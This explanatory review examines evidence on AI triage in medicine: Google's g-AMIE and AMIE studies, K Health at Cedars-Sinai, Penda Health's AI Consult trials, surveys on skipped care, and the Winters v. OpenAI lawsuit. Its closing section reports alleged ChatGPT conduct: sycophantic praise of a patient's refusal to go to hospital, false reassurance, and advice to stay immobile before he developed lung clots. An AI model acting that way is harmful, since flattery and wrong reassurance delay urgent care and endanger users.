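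1. g-AMIE, which runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, interviews the patient by text. It takes a general history, draws up a provisional list of diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow the list. At the end it summarises what it has learned and asks whether anything is wrong or missing.
2. A second program checks each reply before the patient sees it. If a reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation meant for that patient, the program rewrites it.
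3. g-AMIE writes a note for the physician, with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message that tells the patient the probable diagnosis and next steps.
4. A primary care physician reads the note and the draft message, and can look up the whole conversation. The physician edits whatever needs editing, then either sends the message or asks the patient to come for a consultation.

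Actors played the patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each scenario went through the process three times, with one interview by g-AMIE, one by one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and one by one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians chatted by text, were not allowed to give advice, and wrote a note and a draft message afterwards.

Twenty more experienced physicians then acted as overseers, without knowing whether a person or an AI had done the interview. A separate panel of 19 physicians rated the notes and messages before and after the overseers' edits, so this is one of the few studies to measure directly how a physician's review affects an AI's advice.

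| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by an AI | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis section | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Panel rated the whole process favorably after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

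Overseers sent g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 scenarios and asked to see the patient in the other four. g-AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians.

### What the overseers' edits changed

Across all three groups, the overseers thought that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant change. For g-AMIE, they said this most often about the plan, in half of the scenarios.

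The panel rated g-AMIE's diagnoses better after the overseers' edits in 4 of the 60 scenarios, worse in 13 and no different in the other 43. If we count these ratings as corrected and spoiled answers, the overseers corrected 6.7% and spoiled 21.7%, so the override condition fails. The same overseers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10, because they had more to correct there.

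The overseers may have been more helpful than this suggests. g-AMIE's diagnoses started with high ratings, so random variation between ratings was more likely to lower them than raise them. Many edits shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnoses, which a busy colleague might appreciate more than a panel asked to assess the quality of the diagnosis. After the edits, the plan's recommendations for tests were worse, but those for follow-up were better.

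The panel also judged that overseers had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's scenarios. Panel members and overseers both had a median of 12 years in practice, so experience is no reason to trust one group's judgment over the other's. The patients were invented, so no later outcome can show which group was right.

Vedadi and colleagues found that overseers did consistently correct errors of fact, which they could catch by checking the note against the conversation. g-AMIE sometimes left out or invented details, about as often as the clinicians misremembered details. In one note, it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

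An overseer who wants to correct the diagnosis itself has no such source to check, because they know only what g-AMIE asked and what the patient chose to type.

### Missed escalations

For triage, the most relevant part of the plan is escalation, the decision that a patient needs more urgent or intensive care. The panel found few unnecessary escalations but several missing ones, in both g-AMIE's and the clinicians' plans. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants did slightly better than g-AMIE on escalation. Overseers often added escalations in all three groups, so they caught this kind of under-triage at least some of the time.

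In one scenario, a 47-year-old woman had burning stomach pain, nausea and some weight loss. g-AMIE asked about her meals, medicines, family and previous illnesses, but not about what her vomit looked like. When it summarised the conversation and asked whether it had missed anything, she mentioned for the first time that she had vomited something like coffee grounds twice in the past week. This is a typical sign of bleeding in the stomach or upper gut.

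g-AMIE's draft message recommended an urgent endoscopy, a drug to reduce stomach acid and a referral to a specialist. The overseer added that this advice assumed her symptoms were stable, and that she should go to hospital if the vomiting returned or if she had severe pain, fever or bloody stools. Then the overseer sent the message.

The addition made the advice safer, but it is debatable whether it was safe enough, because another physician might have sent her to hospital that day. The final open question worked well here, but the woman was an actor with a script. A real patient might not have known to mention the coffee grounds, and the overseer would then have approved a note with no sign of bleeding.

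The overseers had only two buttons, one to send the message and one to request a consultation. In interviews afterwards, they asked for ways to call the patient, order tests or arrange emergency care, including an ambulance. They also said they would always want to verify certain warning signs themselves.

A clinic that used this arrangement for triage would also have to change the restriction on advice. Vedadi and colleagues define individual advice to include referrals and other interventions, but someone with crushing chest pain needs to hear "call an ambulance" during the chat, before any physician has opened the note.

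### Time saved, and how fair the comparison was

Physicians spent about 40% less time overseeing g-AMIE than physicians in an earlier, similar study spent on complete text consultations. Typing is a slow way to consult, so the saving over a telephone call could be smaller. Overseers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because its notes were longer. Those interviewed described the editing as mentally tiring.

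Vedadi and colleagues say that their design probably underestimates clinicians. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and to discuss it with the patient during the consultation, but in this study they were not allowed to share it. They also received no training in the restricted format and could not see or hear the patient. The warning-sign scores are hard to interpret because a good clinician would not ask every question on the list. The researchers, who work for Google, think the overseers' lack of training also lowered the AI's results.

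The study can't measure automation bias because the overseers did not know when they were reading an AI's work. A physician who knows that software wrote the note might check it more carefully, or might trust it more after reading a few hundred good ones. Also, no group of physicians saw the same patients in the ordinary way, free to examine them and give advice. The results therefore show that g-AMIE did better than clinicians at a job designed for g-AMIE, but not how its supervised advice would compare with a normal visit.

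## Clinics that use AI with a clinician in charge

Google has also tested AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot related to g-AMIE, with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults who had booked an urgent visit at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and nearly all of them then had an ordinary appointment. The chats took place between April and November 2025. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

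AMIE asked about the problem, summarised it so the patient could correct mistakes, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinic's staff received the transcript and a summary. Patients therefore read possible diagnoses before any clinician had approved them, which g-AMIE's rules did not allow.

### A physician watching every chat

An internist followed each chat live on the patient's shared screen. The internist had to interrupt if the patient might harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed by the chat, or asked to stop, or if the conversation could lead to clinical harm. No chat had to be stopped. After each chat, the internist spoke with the patient to answer questions and correct any errors.

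The supervising physicians commented on the case on three occasions. On the first, they asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. On the second, they explained when the patient should seek emergency care. On the third, they corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The first two comments didn't correct an outright error, but they dealt with urgency, and a count of safety stops leaves them out.

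Assigning one physician to each chat is too expensive for routine use. Brodeur and colleagues mention a cheaper arrangement at the company Alan, where a physician must rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. This review would catch most bad advice about a rash soon enough, but 15 minutes is a long delay for someone with a stroke.

### What a hundred chats can rule out

Zero stops in 100 chats does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each chat has a probability *p* of needing a stop, the probability of seeing none in 100 is

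$$(1-p)^{100}$$

If *p* is 3%, the chance that none of 100 chats needs stopping is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the result is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 3%. A clinic with 10,000 such chats a year could have as many as 300 that needed stopping. The upper limit after *n* chats with no such event is about 3/*n*, so it would take about 3,000 of them to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

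Even the 3% limit applies only to patients who the clinic's triage staff had already decided did not need emergency care. The researchers also excluded mental health complaints, known pregnancy, patients whose main language was not English and anyone who had only a phone to chat on. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits during the study were by people over 60, but only 39% of the participants said they were 50 or older. AMIE never had to recognise a patient who needed to go to the emergency department immediately, and Brodeur and colleagues say that its ability to do this safely in real use has not been studied.

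However, the initial sorting missed the concerns of two of the 114 people who started the study's chat session. One turned out to have a concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, rather than the concern in their booking, so the researchers withdrew both. A long conversation before the visit can evidently bring out concerns that a short booking call misses, which favors AI intake.

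Two of the 100 patients missed their appointments, one because she was outside Massachusetts and could not legally have a telehealth visit from there, and the other because the symptoms had gone. Their records showed no harm. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that patients will use AI instead of seeing a clinician, but these patients already had appointments, and AMIE told them to discuss its suggestions at those visits.

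### Similar diagnoses, less practical plans

Three physicians read each patient's record eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list had included it, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients who attended (90%). It was in the top three for 75% of patients and first for 56%.

The reference standard was weaker for 52 of the 98 patients because no test had confirmed their diagnosis. Their diagnosis often rested on the judgment of the clinician at the visit. The researchers had sent that clinician AMIE's list, so AMIE would count as correct if the clinician adopted one of its suggestions. Accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, among the 46 patients with a confirming test.

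AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the clinician saw. A panel of internists compared these plans with the clinicians' own, after software had put both into the same format. They found no significant difference in appropriateness (p = 0.1), safety (p = 1.0), or the quality of the lists of diagnoses (p = 0.6). But they rated the clinicians' plans more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

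This fits the information available to each side. AMIE could not see the patient's record or examine anyone, so it made sense for it to consider more possibilities and suggest more tests. The clinicians had the record, the patient and AMIE's transcript, so the study compared AMIE alone with clinicians who could use AMIE's work. The clinicians' extra information made their plans more practical but not measurably safer, though a difference in safety would have been hard to detect with 98 patients who had already been judged not to need emergency care.

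The raters were not supposed to know who had written each plan, but some probably recognised AMIE's style. They guessed in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right. Brodeur and colleagues note that correct guesses made up 59% of all cases, which they take as a sign that the blinding worked. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study.

Clinicians returned a survey for 60 of the visits, and in 16 they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In 57% of the other 44, they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, they said visits had shifted from collecting information to checking it. This saves time, but several supervisors warned that clinicians might rely too heavily on AMIE or fix on its first suggestions. AMIE's confidence would not help them notice a mistake, because it rose during conversations whether or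 not the final list was right.

No group of patients went through the clinic without AMIE, so the study can't show whether it improved their care.

### When physicians and an AI disagreed

Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care service in the United States, offers a more direct comparison on more patients. Software from K Health asks the patient about 25 questions in five minutes, reads their medical record, and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and decides. The software, which is not a language model, combines fixed rules with several statistical models trained on medical records.

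*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits from June and July 2024. The software and the physician agreed fully in 262 of them. Four experienced physicians reviewed all 199 disagreements and a sample of the agreements, with two or three reviewers for each visit.

The reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 67.1%. They preferred the AI's in 20.8% of visits and the physician's in 11.3%, and rated the two equal in the rest. They considered 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful, a difference that could be due to chance.

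Reviewers also gave their reasons in 111 visits where they rated the two differently and considered at least one inadequate or harmful:

| Main reason for the lower rating, as a share of the 111 visits | Physician did worse | AI did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a needed in-person referral | 15.2% | 5.9% |
| Overlooked risk factors or warning signs | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Sent the patient to the emergency department needlessly | not listed | 8.0% |
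| Left out tests, or treated without testing | 22.8% | 3.3% |
| Departed from guidelines | 16.3% | not listed |
| Relied on a history that changed during the visit | not listed | 6.2% |
| Made a diagnosis that the video view contradicted | not listed | 4.4% |

The first three rows concern triage. Physicians missed a needed referral for about 17 patients and the AI for about 7, while the AI sent about 9 patients to the emergency department needlessly. The AI was therefore more cautious. The two performed about equally if a missed referral counts the same as a needless emergency visit, and the AI did better if a missed referral counts for more. But some of the missed referrals were to specialists for problems that were not urgent, such as a third sinus infection within a year.

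The abstract suggests that the AI was better at identifying critical warning signs, but the difference in the row for warning signs is about five visits against three. The missed referrals are better evidence for the claim.

Physicians did better when the video visit revealed something the questionnaire had not. Some patients told the physician something different from what they had typed, for instance about whether they were short of breath. In other cases, the physician saw something on video that the questionnaire could not show, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. The reviewers had only a transcript of the video visit, so they could credit a physician for seeing something only if the physician had mentioned it.

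Other features of the study favor the AI. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from it, K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the review. The researchers also chose complaints on which the software had proved accurate in earlier work. About two thirds of the AI's lead came from urinary complaints, where a typical fault was failing to order a urine culture for someone with repeated infections, which is poor care but has little to do with urgency.

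When the software estimated an intermediate probability that a patient needed emergency care, it suggested only that the physician consider emergency care. Zeltzer and colleagues excluded all 133 of these visits, about a fifth of the 639 with complete records. This is the most important exclusion for triage, because the excluded visits include those where the decision about emergency care was hardest. Handing such patients to a physician is sensible, but the study doesn't show how well the physicians did with them.

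The study also does not measure how well physicians review an AI's advice, because they had to scroll down to see the recommendations and nobody recorded whether they did. If most of them never looked, the study compared two nearly independent opinions. The researchers did not follow the patients afterwards, so the reviewers' opinion is the only standard.

### An AI that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians make the decisions and a program called AI Consult checks them, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Whenever a clinical officer finishes part of the patient's record, AI Consult sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It then shows a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for moderate concern, or a red warning that the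 clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the program in 15 clinics from late January to mid-April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to it. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. The absolute rates below are calculated from the published reductions for the main period, which began in March.

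| Records with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | about 28% | about 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

These are substantial reductions in high error rates. Two raters often disagreed about whether a record contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29), but such disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create one. A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the records, and AI Consult led clinicians to write longer notes (a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 in the other group). Some of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better documentation of the same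 care.

Patients reported no clear benefit. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the call.

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis, selected the 108 physicians and employs seven of the authors. The panel knew nothing about AI Consult, which limits how far OpenAI's involvement could have influenced the ratings, but that involvement is still a good reason to want a trial led by someone else.

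### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The tool again used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Many of the researchers came from the Kenya Medical Research Institute–Wellcome Trust programme and the University of Birmingham, though Penda staff also took part.

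Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favor of AI Consult (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results favor different groups, probably because the clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to each. At one clinic, clinicians with AI Consult saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401.

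Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, from 13 fewer treatment failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. This is fair in absolute terms, but an odds ratio of 0.55 would mean that AI Consult prevented nearly half of the failures. The trial therefore neither establishes nor rules out a benefit that patients would care about.

Expert reviewers again preferred the records of clinicians who had AI Consult. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high as for clinicians without it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The University of Birmingham announced this result in a press release titled *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. However, there was no measurable difference in how patients fared over two weeks. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover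 anyway, which leaves little room to improve outcomes.

### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the AI in the trial, along with the clinicians' responses. They considered 918 warnings mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases.

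Since only 42 warnings were unsafe, at least 674 of the unjustified responses were to sound or neutral advice. The main problem was that clinicians underused good advice, the opposite of the automation bias in Qazi's trials with planted errors. An important difference between the settings is that Penda's clinicians had already made a decision when the warning appeared, and changing it could mean going back on what they had told the patient.

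Coaching seems to help clinicians act on the program's warnings. In the first weeks of the earlier study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda then had colleagues coach clinicians and told each clinician how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among those who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among those who could not. The reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small and uncertain before the coaching began. The later trial added no incentives to use the program, which may be one reason the program's effects on patients were hard to detect.

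A high acceptance rate is not a good target in itself, though, because staff who are rewarded for clearing red warnings may also clear the roughly 4% that are wrong. A green response also did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. In the earlier study, the physician panel found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of records where AI Consult's last response on the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red.

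### Two deaths and the warnings before them

Neither Kenyan study scored triage decisions separately, but two deaths in the first show why those decisions matter. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, saw a clinician without access to AI Consult. The program, running silently for comparison, produced several red warnings that recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. AI Consult recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw this advice, because the program did not yet display red warnings reliably.

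Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable with correct use of the program. They may be right, since the warnings concerned the right organs. But about 40% of all visits without access to AI Consult ended with an unresolved red warning, which makes a warning before a death weaker evidence that the program could have prevented it. Staff filed five safety reports about patients in that group, and three had warnings that might have helped, but about two of the five would be expected to have some kind of red warning by chance alone.

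Clinicians describe similar successes. One who uses the program told Michigan Public that she would have missed a boy's condition without its warning, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases show that a warning can change what happens to a patient, but not how often it does, or how many people went for unnecessary tests because of other warnings.

The safety reports also describe three cases in which the program failed to suggest a safer alternative. In one of them, a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have had. In three other cases, the program could not have helped because the clinician had not entered the necessary details or the patient had left before care was complete. An AI that checks a clinician's notes depends on the clinician to notice and record the symptoms.

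### How many patients it takes to count serious misses

Serious harm is too rare in primary care for studies of this size to compare its rate between groups. In the randomised trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult, but Agweyu and colleagues point out that the numbers are far too small to show that it was as safe as ordinary care. They estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

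A standard calculation shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI reduces hospitalisations and deaths from 4 to 3 per 1,000 patients. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.004(0.996)+0.003(0.997)\right]}{(0.004-0.003)^2} \approx 55{,}000$$

patients, or 110,000 altogether. The number rises further when each clinician treats many of the patients, because their results are not independent. It would take just as many patients to detect that an AI had made things worse by the same amount.

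A clinic can learn more from fewer patients if it includes those who are most at risk. The Boston study sent them elsewhere before the chat began, and the Cedars-Sinai comparison excluded them when the software's confidence was low. A clinic could include such patients without exposing them to untested advice by running an AI silently, as Penda did for half of its clinicians. It could record what the AI and the clinician each recommended and later check which had recognised the emergencies.

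This works only if someone finds out what happened to the patients whom both the clinician and the AI considered safe to send home. In the Boston study, researchers read every participant's record eight weeks later, and in the Kenyan trial they lost track of only 90 of roughly 9,700 patients. In Penda's earlier study, about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call, and that group would include any who were in hospital or had died.

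## Surveys, case reports and a lawsuit about care skipped after a chatbot's reassurance

Nobody tracks the people who ask a chatbot about a symptom and then decide not to see a clinician, so most of what we know about them comes from surveys. In three surveys from late 2025 and early 2026, the share of users who skipped care or did not seek it ranged from 14% to 58%. The range is wide mostly because the surveys asked different questions.

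### Fourteen million skipped visits

The West Health-Gallup survey, which had the best question of the three, asked people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days whether the answer had led them to skip a provider visit they would otherwise have made. 14% said it had. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million US adults, as does West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026), a press release about the same survey.

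That projection of 14 million is too high. At 14%, it would require 100 million adults to have used AI for health information in a single month, but according to the release, only about 66 million (25% of adults) had ever done so. Fourteen percent of 66 million is 9.2 million. Even this is an upper limit, because the 14% applies only to people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, and the release doesn't give their number. If half of the 66 million had used it that recently, the figure would be 4.6 million.

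The release also says that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". It would be surprising if 84% of any large group of adults had seen a provider within 30 days. The 84% and the 14% add up to nearly everyone, so the 84% is probably the share who answered "no" to the question about skipping a visit, which would include people who had never considered one.

Some users reported the opposite effect, with 22% saying AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier and 19% saying it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Eleven percent said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. These are all opinions about what would have happened otherwise, which the users had no way to check. Someone who still believes a chatbot's wrong reassurance about a lump would not report unsafe advice.

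### Not following up

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026. In the previous year, 29% had asked an AI tool about their physical health and 16% about their mental health. Of those who asked about physical health, 42% did not follow up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 58% of those who asked about mental health. The two groups had only 407 and 234 people, so the margins of error are 6 and 8 percentage points.

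The 42% is three times the West Health-Gallup figure, but it covers everyone who did not see a provider afterwards, and many had no reason to. About two thirds of those who asked about physical health had used AI to explain a test, a result or a diagnosis, and some of them had presumably just seen a doctor. Others had looked up general information. Only a little over half had asked for help deciding whether to seek care, and the poll results don't show how many of them then did not see a provider.

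In the KFF poll, 19% of users said being unable to afford a provider was a major reason they used AI, and 18% said the same of having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. KFF did not ask people why they had not followed up, so these figures do not measure whether cost or access kept them from doing so. Among users under 30, 38% named access as a major reason for using AI and 29% named cost. For these people, the alternative to a chatbot may have been no advice at all. Raynes and Maese found that 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

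### A country where the visit is free

In the United Kingdom, patients don't pay to see a GP, so cost should matter much less. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a March 2026 online survey of 2,093 adults, in which 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another National Health Service (NHS) service. Among the 866 people who had used a chatbot for any health purpose, 21% had at some time decided against seeking professional advice because of a chatbot's answer.

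Long waits seem to lead people in Britain to use AI for health questions, as cost does in the United States. A quarter of the health users had turned to AI because they were waiting too long for NHS services. Even more, 39%, had done so because they weren't sure whether their concern was serious enough to contact a GP, which is a triage question.

Of the same 866 people, 76% said a chatbot had at some point encouraged them to seek professional advice. The survey did not measure how many of them then sought it.

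The British and American results are hard to reconcile. If a random 14% of American users skipped a visit each month, about 84% would skip at least one within a year (1 − 0.86¹² = 0.84). But only 21% of British users said a chatbot had ever discouraged them from seeking care. Perhaps a small group of Americans skips visits repeatedly, the two countries differ, or people asked about the past 30 days also counted earlier visits. If a small group is skipping repeatedly, fewer people are at risk than the monthly figure implies, but each of them is at risk more often.

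### From skipped visits to harm

Harm depends on who needed care and on what each person would have done without the chatbot, so none of these percentages measures it. The example below uses invented numbers. The first two make the totals match the American surveys, with 14% put off by the chatbot and 42% not following up.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom. Without it, 6,600 would have seen a clinician and 3,400 would not have. Because of its answers, 1,400 of the first group stay home and 600 of the second group see a clinician.

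| Without the chatbot | After the chatbot | People | Needed care, assumption A | Needed care, assumption B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have gone | Go | 5,200 | no change | no change |
| Would have gone | Stay home | 1,400 | 70 (5%) | 140 (10%) |
| Would not have gone | Go | 600 | 90 (15%) | 90 (15%) |
| Would not have gone | Stay home | 2,800 | no change | no change |

In total, 4,200 people don't follow up, but two thirds would have stayed home anyway. The chatbot changed the decision only for the people in the middle two rows.

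Under assumption A, 70 people who needed care miss it and 90 get care they would otherwise have missed, so the chatbot does slightly more good than harm. Under assumption B, 140 people miss care they needed and the same 90 get it. The survey answers would be the same in both cases. By this count, the chatbot did more harm than good if more than 6.4% (90 of 1,400) of the people it dissuaded from seeking care needed it.

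The count also wrongly treats every missed visit as equal, so waiting a week with an ear infection counts the same as waiting a week with a blood clot. Under assumption A, 1,330 of the displaced visits were unnecessary, and avoiding them saved those patients time and money and freed appointments for other people. King's College London likewise says of its own figures that some of the cases were probably too minor to need care and that nobody can tell which.

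Surveys can't fill in the last two columns of the table, because respondents don't know whether they needed care. Someone has to examine the respondents, or at least find out later what was wrong with them.

### Single cases

A case report published in Vienna in 2024 describes a patient who relied on ChatGPT to assess symptoms of a transient ischemic attack, a temporary interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain. ChatGPT's reassurance delayed the diagnosis.

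The symptoms of a transient ischemic attack usually pass within an hour or so, which can make a chatbot's false reassurance seem correct. But the attack is a warning that a stroke may follow, often within days, and treatment in that time can prevent it. A clinician who hears that the symptoms have gone should still want to see the patient quickly.

Such a report shows that a chatbot's wrong answer can delay care for a serious illness. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody writes up the patients whom a chatbot correctly reassured, and a patient who dies at home may leave no record of having asked. OpenAI puts the number of people asking at more than 300 million a week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If ChatGPT wrongly reassured one in a million of them about something dangerous, that would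 be 300 people a week. A handful of published cases is therefore consistent with either a very low error rate or a much higher one.

### Winters v. OpenAI

The most detailed account of a chatbot keeping someone from care comes from a lawsuit, in which one side chose the evidence. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 21, 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*, or July 22, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. It is reportedly the first lawsuit to argue that the maker of a general-purpose chatbot is liable for bad medical advice (The Next Web, *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice in first case*).

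The allegations concern GPT-4o, which Winters used from June 2024. No court has established that they are true. The account below comes from Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers wrote.

Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that his doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. At first ChatGPT answered his health questions cautiously. When he asked in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, it explained when to seek medical attention and recommended consulting a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test result in February 2025, it interpreted the result without sending him to a doctor and offered to help with a treatment plan. The lawyers say disclaimers like the one in October became rarer as he used the chatbot more, and they include a graph of this that they made themselves.

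On June 4, 2025, he suddenly became dizzy at home. Four days later he was so dizzy that he had to stop mid-sermon. Church staff called an emergency crew, who examined him and told him his condition appeared stable. ChatGPT told him to take it easy. It then attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and assured him that he was right to stay in his recliner.

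On June 10 he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph from the floor showing how far he was from his chair and asked how to get back. ChatGPT told him how to move across the floor, then advised him to recline, drink, breathe and avoid food for about an hour. The complaint doesn't mention any advice to call for help.

Later, ChatGPT allegedly told him his condition would be serious only after eight to ten more episodes. When he wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On the morning of July 13 he asked about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was probably "another minor piece of the long story". Hours later he was in intensive care with clots in both lungs.

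The last of these exchanges is the easiest to judge as triage, if the complaint reports it correctly. Long immobility is a well-known cause of clots in the deep veins of the legs and pelvis, and groin pain can be a sign of one. The patient had spent five weeks in a recliner, and ChatGPT had that information because it had been advising him to stay there. A physician who knew this would probably have asked about swelling in the leg and sent him for a scan that day.

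### Two explanations for one embolism

According to the complaint, the hospital's doctors concluded that the embolism developed because Winters moved so little. They also thought that a series of smaller embolisms might have caused the symptoms that ChatGPT called dysautonomia.

If the first opinion fully explains what happened, the dizziness had some other cause, and ChatGPT contributed to the embolism by encouraging him to stay still. The failure would then be harmful treatment advice more than missed urgency. How much ChatGPT contributed is uncertain because, according to the complaint, the dizziness itself was the main reason he was confined to the recliner, and he might have spent much of June there without any encouragement.

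If smaller clots did cause the dizziness, ChatGPT failed to recognise a dangerous illness for more than five weeks. The emergency crew who examined him on June 8 apparently didn't recognise it either, but they saw him only once, shortly after the episode. ChatGPT received new information for another five weeks, including about the later episode in which he could not stand up, so the crew's mistake does little to excuse ChatGPT's. Both explanations can also be partly right, with small clots making him dizzy and the recliner producing larger ones.

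A court would have to decide, among other things, whether Winters would have gone to a doctor without the chatbot. He was already frustrated with doctors before he used it, and he stayed in his recliner against the advice of people around him. His lawyers argue that he ignored that advice because of ChatGPT. The complaint quotes a small selection from several hundred messages of medical advice, and OpenAI may cite others.

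### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He added that it is misguided to blame chatbots alone when a person's care goes wrong. The company's terms of service require users to agree not to rely on its output in place of professional advice. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told CBS News that disclaimers can protect a company, but only until the chatbot's statements contradict them.

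Winters wants damages and a court order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. He never used ChatGPT Health, which came out six months after his embolism. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so an order about the older model would change little for users today.

Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* reports that the Judicial Council of California has placed a group of other lawsuits over GPT-4o before a single court in San Francisco. Those cases mostly concern suicide and self-harm. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers on August 4, 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Winters's case, filed in the same court over the same model, could join them.

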